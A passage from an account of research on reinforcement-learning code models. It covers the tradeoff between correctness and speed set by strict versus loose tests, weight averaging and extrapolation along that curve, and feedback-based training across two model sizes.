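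In one problem, the task is to find where horizontal bars come to rest after falling through a grid. A model trained on the smallest inputs simulated the fall step by step and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on all the tests tried a more sophisticated method and got it wrong every time. The pattern also holds across problems. In 43.7% of the cases where the model trained with the loosest tests failed by using too much time or memory, the model trained with the strictest tests gave a wrong answer.

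A program that runs out of time may also contain a hidden bug. To check, the researchers reran such programs with 100 times the time limit and asked another language model to judge the ones that still failed. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of these failures as bugs, depending on the setting, but the tradeoff remained.

### Averaging and extrapolating along the curve

Averaging two of the trained models recovered the curve between them, as in a rewarded soup. Let α be the weight on the model trained with strict tests and 1 − α the weight on the one trained with loose tests. The researchers also tried values of α outside 0 to 1. Setting α = 1.5 goes past the strict model by half the distance between the two, and α = −0.5 goes the same distance past the loose one. These extrapolated models continued the same curve, with fewer slow programs and more wrong ones past the strict model, and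 the reverse past the loose one.

When the models could call a Python tool, the solve rate stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, it fell because the models increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a valid program. The 7-billion-parameter model had a narrower usable range. Extrapolation may also work less well for other pairs of goals. When the researchers mixed a model trained to succeed on its first attempt with one trained to succeed within eight attempts, the most extreme extrapolations did worse on both measures.

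Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. At α = 2, programs for problems that both models solved ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast.

Although the solve rate is flat, the set of problems solved changes greatly with α. Of the 123 hard problems, about a quarter were solved at every value of α, and nearly half at only some values. The best single model solved 66 problems at least once, while a pool of averaged and extrapolated models solved 88. A developer who can generate several programs and test them can therefore solve more problems with the pool than with any one model on the curve.

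### Moving the curve with and without a larger model

The researchers also tried to move the curve without changing the base model. First, they gave partial credit for programs that passed the easier tests. This reward is the average of the six original rewards, so it is another weighting of them, and the resulting models fell on the existing curve.

In a second method, after a failed attempt during training, the model was given its own program and a summary of the test results, then asked for a new solution. A control gave it the same number of extra attempts without that information. With both methods, the 32-billion-parameter model produced fewer slow programs, but only feedback also reduced the number of wrong ones. The model solved 62.6% of all problems with feedback, compared with 61.2% for the control. But on hard problems alone the solve rates were almost identical, at 30.9% and 30.8%,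 and the gains were less consistent in other settings. The feedback may have moved the curve outward a little, which would mean that the original curve wasn't the base model's limit.

The difference between model sizes was larger. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the tradeoff only on hard problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model already showed it on medium ones. This fits the idea that correctness and efficiency conflict only near the limit of a model's ability. A stronger model can write a program that is both fast and correct for a medium problem, so it doesn't have to give up one for the other.

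Size may not fully explain that difference, because the models also differed in pre-training and fine-tuning. The larger model was CWM, which Meta built for code research, and the smaller one was Qwen 2.5, which the researchers had fine-tuned on public reasoning data.

To isolate the effect of capability, a developer could fine-tune several sizes of one model family with the same data, rewards and tuning effort. Tracing the whole tradeoff curve at each size would separate a change in the model's threshold from a change in how well it tells cases apart. The test prompts should be hard enough that even the largest model makes plenty of errors, and the same judge should score every model. Comparing short and long reasoning in each model would also test the effect of capability without changing the parameters.
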